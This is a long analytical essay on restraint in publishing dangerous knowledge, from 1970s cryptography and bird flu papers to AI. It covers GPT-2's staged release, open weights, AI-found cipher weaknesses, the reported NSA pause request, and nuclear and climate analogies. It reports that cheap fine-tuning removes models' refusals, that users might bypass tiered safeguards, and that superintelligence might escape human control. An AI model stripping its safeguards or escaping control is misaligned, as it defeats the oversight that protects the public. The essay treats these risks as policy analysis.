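Most restraint has lasted months or a few years. The long secrets belonged to intelligence agencies and their contractors.

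| What people held back | For how long | Main cost | Evidence that it prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of DNA experiment, 1974 | 7 months | Delayed research | None |
| GCHQ's public-key system, 1973 | 24 years, but only 4 before others found it | No civilian use in those 4 years | None in public |
| IBM's attack on ciphers, about 1974 | About 16 years | Weak ciphers outside the secret | None in public |
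| Details of the bird flu papers, 2011 | About 6 months | Delayed flu monitoring | None |
| Gene sequence of a new botulinum toxin, 2013 | More than a year | Others could not check the finding | Very little |

Californian scientists withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Government researchers later found that one did, so the danger was much smaller than it had looked. Secrecy probably delayed this discovery, because fewer laboratories could test the claim.

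None of these cases proves that restraint was useless. The NSA may have read important messages because foreign designers didn't know about IBM's method, and if so, the evidence is in its files. Nobody has such files for biology, because when someone never learns how to make a virus, the attack they might have carried out leaves no record.

The absence of known attacks since publication is equally poor evidence that openness is safe. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the bird flu papers in an attack in the fourteen years since they appeared. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, the probability of fourteen years without one would be 87 per cent. Even at 19 per cent a year, it would be about one in twenty. The record therefore rules out only very high risks, but even a risk far below 1 per cent a year would be intolerable for a disease that could kill millions.

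The best evidence that limiting publication helped comes from the screening programs, because engineers could test them before and after the fix. The Microsoft team had a specific flaw, a few people who could fix it, and a reason to publish afterward. The bird flu board had none of these, and with no fix for the virus in prospect, it could not say when the restriction it was asking for should end.

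## Release and restriction of AI models and findings, 2019–2026

A company that develops AI has more to decide than the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, which had to decide only what the journals should print. People can misuse the company's published methods, the finished model or a discovery that someone makes with it.

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Most users don't have the weights and instead send requests to a copy of the model on the developer's machines.

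| What a developer can share | What a user still needs | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, in papers or code | Data, computing power and skilled staff | No |
| Trained weights | Computers that can run the model | No, once someone has downloaded them |
| Access to a running model | An account | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
| Findings made with a model | Sometimes only the ability to read them | No |

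Companies that worry about misuse therefore tend to keep the weights and sell access, though they also have commercial reasons for doing so.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on the method but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because the company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It immediately released a version about a twelfth the size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

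By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees in computer science, had posted their own version of the full model. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, as Tom Simonite reported in *OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-created It Anyway* (2019). Because the method was public, withholding the weights delayed even people with modest resources by only about six months.

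OpenAI used the delay to study the risk. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model added little danger. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it might have missed some because spammers don't disclose which program wrote their messages. Many researchers nonetheless concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger from the start. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through its own servers, which let it cut off abusers and charge for access.

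### Flaws with and without a patch

People arguing over GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows perhaps 90 days for a repair, and then publishes the flaw. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this custom suits AI research. They concluded that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work.

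In their analysis, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if publication brings in more people to look for a solution, but a good solution has to exist and defenders must be able to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software does well on the last two points. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recalls Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Programmers released a fix the day the bug was announced, and website owners could install it quickly. By contrast, nobody can send out an update that helps people recognise a fake voice on the telephone. Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but millions of families also have to learn to doubt a call from a relative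 who needs money.

A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is somewhere in between. Designers can usually offer a different cipher, but both ends of every connection have to adopt it, including cars and bank cards with old chips. Switching also does nothing for messages that a spy has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. An organisation has a problem if:

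years to switch + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break the old cipher

A hospital that needs 3 years to replace its cipher, and whose records must stay private for 20 years, risks having some of them exposed too soon if anyone can break the present cipher within 23 years.

### Open-weight models

Developers have sound reasons to release a model's weights, even though they permanently lose control of the model when they do. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company. Researchers can examine how the model works inside and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a company may replace its model at any time. Open weights also keep a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology and at what price.

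The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that its safeguards are easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests. Nobody monitors what people do with downloaded copies, and the developer can't recall them if it later discovers a danger.

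Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reply that critics should count only the risk open models add to what people can already do with search engines or closed models. This argument, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's first question, was a strong defence while open models offered criminals little beyond a web search, but it gets weaker as the models improve. The defence also depends on how far open models trail closed ones, because a company gains little by restricting a dangerous ability if people can soon download a model that has it.

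The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models on the market. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the best models that exist.

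On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If Epoch AI's estimate holds, people will be able to download a comparable model around spring 2027.

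Attackers were already using weaker models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Open weights helped criminals, but a ban on them would not have stopped attackers from using resold access. Good security practice may no longer be enough if a future model can find flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

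### One model in two versions

A security engineer looking for holes in a hospital's network asks an AI model much the same questions as an attacker would. If the developer blocks these questions, the engineer loses a useful tool, but if it allows them, the hospital loses some protection. Tiered access is an attempt to solve this problem by giving only vetted users the most capable or least restricted version of the model.

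On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Axios reported that OpenAI had planned something similar for Astra, giving trusted testers its strongest cyber abilities first.

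Because the two versions share one model, a user who bypasses Fable's safeguards may gain access to capabilities that Anthropic meant for vetted organisations. An employee of an approved customer could also sell a password to an outsider. A company can respond overnight by closing an account or improving a safeguard, but it cannot do this for weights that people have downloaded.

Governments can set limits too. On 16 October 2026, China, whose developers make the best open-weight models, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt,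 and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The exemption for public technology is sensible, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is public. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that it expected most AI technology to stay freely exportable. But if officials refused licences for the strongest new models, the gap between open and closed models would probably grow, which would benefit both China's own industry and people who want time to prepare defences.

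### Attacks on new ciphers

In 2026 AI companies also had to decide what to do with discoveries about encryption. A large quantum computer, if someone built one, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key systems that protect most internet traffic. Governments and companies are therefore moving to "post-quantum" systems, which rely on different mathematics.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to attack and warned engineers before they adopted HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted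 in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new ciphers.

The next results concerned standards that organisations had begun to adopt. Several post-quantum systems rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking such a system means solving a problem about the grid that seems extremely hard. Designers often choose grids with extra structure to make the system more efficient, but an attacker may be able to exploit that structure.

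Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm can be important in theory but have no practical use.

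| Size of the problem (n) | Exponential attack: 2ⁿ steps | Quasi-polynomial attack: 2 to the power (log₂ n)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |

The second attack is far slower than the first at the smallest size and far faster at the largest. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judges that at the sizes used in current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Ryan (2026) likewise explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

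The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but didn't know whether an improved version would threaten real systems. It still recommended continuing the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It advised engineers to choose the highest security level they could, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace. Other results in the collection increased the panel's confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

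### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA (2026) announced in a joint statement with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The statement said the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

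Officials did not name the affected systems. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies backed the call for a faster switch. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old ones. Soghoian complains that NIST still named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published research.

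Outsiders started guessing what the secret was. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the official guidance told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the choice of methods that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Soviet physicists had similarly learned from gaps in American publications. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported that a source he trusted had told him one 256-bit curve, P-256, was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word in their own sense.

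Cryptographers call a cipher broken once anyone finds an attack that takes clearly less work than its designers intended. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new one took 2¹⁰⁰, the curve would count as broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete the attack. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. Nobody has published the real figure, so outsiders can't tell a serious theoretical advance from an urgent danger. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

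### A reported request to pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

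VandeHei (2026) published a second account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on 6 December. He also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He named no sources. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

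Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. The accounts might be easier to reconcile if officials had asked only for tighter control of certain results, but nobody has published the request, if there was one.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help people attack widely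 used ciphers. They announced no pause, and neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had asked for one. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government had coordinated its own reassurances with theirs.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The companies; US officials confirmed that companies had disclosed such discoveries | Confirmed |
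| There is no immediate threat to the public | The companies; US officials wrote of no immediate and widespread threat | Official assessment, which outsiders can't check |
| The weaknesses affect RSA or elliptic curves | Prince's advice, Valsorda's inference, Schneier's unnamed source | Unconfirmed |
| The US government asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in the press | Disputed by the NSA |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, without named sources | Unconfirmed |

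### Secrecy about results and limits on research

The decision to announce the weaknesses but withhold the methods follows fairly well from Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. A replacement for the old ciphers exists. Engineers need a reason to install it quickly, but they can do so without knowing the attack. But installation is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years for their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and fewer engineers, so they may take longer.

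Soghoian worries that vague warnings will rush people into a switch that costs more and may take down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. No public evidence shows that it did, but the agency both breaks codes and advises on protecting them, so it isn't a neutral judge of what to disclose. The same conflict of interest was part of its dispute with academic cryptographers in the 1970s.

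Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts keeping dangerous results secret while engineers prepare a fix, but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause by honest researchers would not stop their adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

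Her second point matters most here, and it is why the physicists' attempt at silence failed in 1939. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third group with an equally good model could do the same. But perhaps only a handful of companies have such models today. If rivals are a year behind, a pause might give banks and hospitals a year to switch to new ciphers before anyone can steal or repeat a more powerful attack. It would also delay the discovery of flaws in the new ciphers, at a time when they are still cheap to replace. The time between the two companies' discoveries would be evidence of how soon others might follow, but Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates secret.

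## What the nuclear and climate cases imply for advanced AI

People who worry about advanced AI and people who don't both cite the history of the atomic bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the first nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Climate change comes up less often, mostly in arguments about unintended harm. Ord wrote his history of the bomb partly with AI in mind, and he recommends reading it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. The physicists were building a weapon during a total war, while today's AI developers are mostly companies selling a product, so lessons that depended on the war may not apply to them.

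### When experts say it can't happen

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the AI textbook that quotes Bacon, uses the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a warning. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says the official view of nuclear weapons "went from never to sixteen hours". He doesn't expect AI to change that suddenly, because it needs more than one breakthrough. But he says a working chain reaction came only five or six years after Szilard's idea, and he thinks that would be too little time to learn how to control superintelligent machines. The first reactor ran nine years after the idea, but this weakens his point only a little.

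Russell returned to the subject in 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which criticises a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He replies to people who think the problem is too distant to worry about that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

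The history supports him less clearly than it seems to. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that they and Russell draw on the same few stories. When Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, he meant about 10 per cent, and such things do happen one time in ten. All three also probably picked these cases because the experts were wrong. If scientists had confidently dismissed 1,000 inventions and been right about 99 per cent of them, there would still be ten mistakes to cite.

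A reader objected that people who heard only the word "remote" would still have got the wrong impression. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was present, made the more important point that 10 per cent isn't remote if people may die of it.

Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalls that in 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". More than sixty years passed before that looked close. Expert dismissal and expert excitement are both weak evidence. Russell's asteroid argument still holds because it depends on how long the preparations take and how bad the result could be.

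### Ideas leak faster than factories

Ord uses Soviet spying to argue that researchers have to work on AI safety while they make AI more powerful, rather than leave it until just before AI reaches general human ability, as some people have suggested. He argues that even a developer as secure as Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Its rivals would then be close behind, and it would have almost no time for safety. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, helped by communist sympathisers abroad, but suggests that a belief in open technology might lead people to leak secrets today.

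Even with leaked ideas, other countries took years to build a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one four years after the United States, Britain seven, France fifteen and China nineteen. Each country still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, even if spies had given it the plans. An AI company whose methods leak has some similar protection if its rivals lack chips and skilled staff, but it has much less if someone steals a model's weights, because the thief needs only computers to run the model.

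Ord's conclusion is sound for work that people can do early, such as developing tests of how a model behaves. Some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, and for those even a six-month lead would be valuable. A company might also use its lead to get further ahead.

### How belief in a race can start one

The Manhattan Project's scientists were racing a German programme that had given up on a quick bomb in 1942. American advisers likewise overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, they warned that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union then built a very large force of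 its own. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2022 article on arms races warns that governments could repeat the mistake with new technologies.

A mistaken belief can come true. Suppose, for example, that two governments can each develop AI carefully or rush. The numbers measure how good each result is for one government, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
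|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Rush | 7 | 3 |

Suppose two governments developing advanced AI each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 3 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. Both therefore do best if both are careful. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will be careful expects a payoff of 6 from being careful and 5.4 from rushing, so it is careful. If an alarming intelligence report lowers that chance to 40 per cent, it expects 4 from being careful and 4.6 from rushing, so it rushes. Its rival then has good reason to rush too.

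In this example, better intelligence about the rival and regular contact could prevent the race. They would not help if rushing past a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 7, because rushing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance think AI fits this second case.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI races are an old problem with known solutions. They point out that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. They also think careless use of AI causes accidents mostly at home, so governments have little reason to compete by permitting it. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons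 but not nuclear power stations. However, their argument leaves out military AI, where governments most fear falling behind.

American and Chinese companies really are competing, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Outsiders know much less about whether China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first or mainly wants AI in the country's factories and offices.

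### Uranium and AI chips

Nuclear controls have worked best where governments could monitor a scarce material. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

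In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. A data centre with 100,000 of them uses well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Chips also become obsolete within several years, while uranium-235 lasts practically forever, so a country that can't make good chips has to keep buying them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the comparison fails. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the core methods are well known and other countries can match the leading models within months. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, but one that can't keep dangerous abilities away from the public while people can download capable models or pay to use them. This argument is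 much stronger for using models than for training them, because chip controls can limit who trains the most powerful models but not who runs a model once its weights are public.

Better methods also weaken the controls by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount fell to a third each year, a slower decline than some recent estimates, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four.

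Controls on uranium became less effective over time, as controls on AI chips may. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore was too plentiful for this control to last. Small teams later built centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the other methods. Controlling uranium still delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by years, while controlling chips may delay the spread of any particular AI ability by only months. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once.

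### An inspection agency for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea.

Such an agency could count chips, read electricity meters and check whether companies had reported their largest training runs. Judging what a model can do would be harder, because users sometimes discover new abilities months after its release. The agency could not tell what the owner intends to do with the model. The American consultants of 1946 rejected inspection partly for that reason, and wanted an international authority to own the dangerous nuclear plants.

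The equivalent for AI would be a single international laboratory, the only one allowed to build the most powerful systems. Nobody would have to judge a country's intentions, since any other large project would be a violation. But governments would have to take over the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have enormous power.

An AI agency might offer its members chips or access to the best models, much as the IAEA offers help with nuclear energy, but its members would have to persuade rival companies and governments to supply them. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets or gain access to model weights, so governments would have some of the same reasons to refuse inspections that Stalin had. Kapoor and Narayanan add that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments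 would have to repeat that effort for every new digital technology.

Drawing on the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that radical plans for international control can win broad support that is "tenuous and cynical" (summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). A company risks very little by endorsing an agency that may be decades away.

### Deterrence by sabotage

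*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence. If a country seemed close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this would keep every country from trying. The paper calls the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely methods of sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on them and their power supply. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the strategy pairs deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

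*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no great power would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If so, governments may attack data centres whether or not anyone plans for it, so they would do better to agree beforehand on what would provoke an attack.

Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to deterring a rival's superintelligence project through sabotage. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, so a government must decide from incomplete evidence how close its rival is. If it acts too early, it may start a war for nothing. It may also miss an important advance in methods, because such an advance needs no new building. After the sabotage, the rival can rebuild, or continue elsewhere from a copy of the weights.

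Preventive attacks on nuclear plants are a closer precedent, and their record is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded its secret weapons work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but delayed the programme only briefly. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

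The scheme also conflicts with inspection, because a government that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to keep inspectors out, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) is more optimistic about the nuclear precedent. It argues that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, which might have killed more than 90 million people even if no nuclear weapons were used, and that people should likewise accept the danger of superintelligence for its benefits, above all in medicine. Eighty years without a war between great powers is some evidence that deterrence works. But the essay mentions false alarms in 1983 and 1995, and nobody knows how much of the peace was luck. The essay also accepts that superintelligence may one day escape human control and kill everyone. Deterrence depends on leaders who fear retaliation, and that threat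 might not restrain a machine.

### Harm that builds up without a villain

Climate change is a disaster caused by millions of ordinary decisions. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that AI could also cause harm in a broadly similar way. In their view, sorting the dangers into misuse and accidents overlooks structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. If AI made it much easier to find missile submarines, for instance, two nuclear powers might each fear a first strike. A crisis could then turn into a war that neither wanted, even if all their equipment worked properly.

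The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable AI system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society. Dafoe (2022) gives possible examples: workers' share of income could fall, which would erode the equality that democracy relies on, and AI that filters what people read could increase polarisation. Russell fears that people will let machines run their civilisation until they can no longer run it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops".

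Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual harms deserve more attention than a takeover, though they doubt these could end humanity. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still depends largely on attackers. They worry mainly about companies using AI in the ordinary pursuit of profit, which is closer to burning coal, where the harm is a by-product.

These harms are harder to measure than warming. Every tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect, and Keeling could measure the total from one mountain. Lost jobs and political hatred have no common unit, and AI is only one possible cause of either. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. They named AI as a possible cause but could not say how much of the gap it explained.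 Some of the damage may be easier to repair than warming, though, because a government can redistribute income much faster than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### Companies that profit from the product

Exxon's scientists forecast warming accurately while its executives cast doubt on climate models. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) warns that technology companies could influence research as the tobacco industry did, by funding the academics who study them.

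In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No oil company's chief executive said anything comparable about warming in the 1980s. Critics say such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is and can support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, though a warning can do both and still be sincere.

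People with a stake in the industry also propose policies for it. Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* while running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the American military. His stake is relevant to judging the paper's deterrence scheme, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong. The industry's money doesn't always buy influence. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's congressional elections, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

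Outsiders may be at a greater disadvantage with AI than they were with oil. Anyone could compare Exxon's forecasts with measured temperatures, but only a developer and the testers it gives access to can examine an unreleased model.

### Shared assessments and what follows from them

Governments have created two bodies that resemble the IPCC. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads about 100 experts, who review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and which precautions work, but don't recommend policies. Government nominees comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

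The International AI Safety Report's procedure is much faster than the IPCC's, which matters because AI changes so quickly. Even so, the first edition needed a late note because OpenAI announced results from a stronger model, o3, after the main text was finished. Governments can also ignore the report more easily because they don't approve each sentence.

The UN General Assembly set up the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and report every year to a meeting of governments. The panel gives a say to countries without large AI companies. But the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposed the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026.

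Both bodies have a harder job than Charney's group, which could calculate a range for future warming from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Experts who agree on what today's models do in tests can still disagree completely about the next ten years.

Agreement on the facts may not be enough to change behaviour. Governments approved the IPCC's reports for decades while emissions rose. Yet they signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The low cost of replacing CFCs seems to have mattered more than certainty. For AI, research that makes safe systems cheaper to build may therefore do more than another report on the dangers.

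### What neither precedent contains

| | Nuclear weapons | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route to harm | Deliberate use | Ordinary use | Misuse, accidents, ordinary use, and systems that act against their users' wishes |
| Who builds or supplies it | Governments | Companies, for billions of customers | A few leading companies, with many others behind them |
| Ease of copying | Hard, because the material is scarce | Anyone can buy fuel | Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing |
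| Visibility | Tests and large plants are easy to see, small centrifuge plants are not | Emissions are measurable, but the harm comes later | Data centres are easy to see, unreleased models are not |
| Speed | Under seven years from fission to the first bomb | Decades to centuries | Months between one generation of models and the next |

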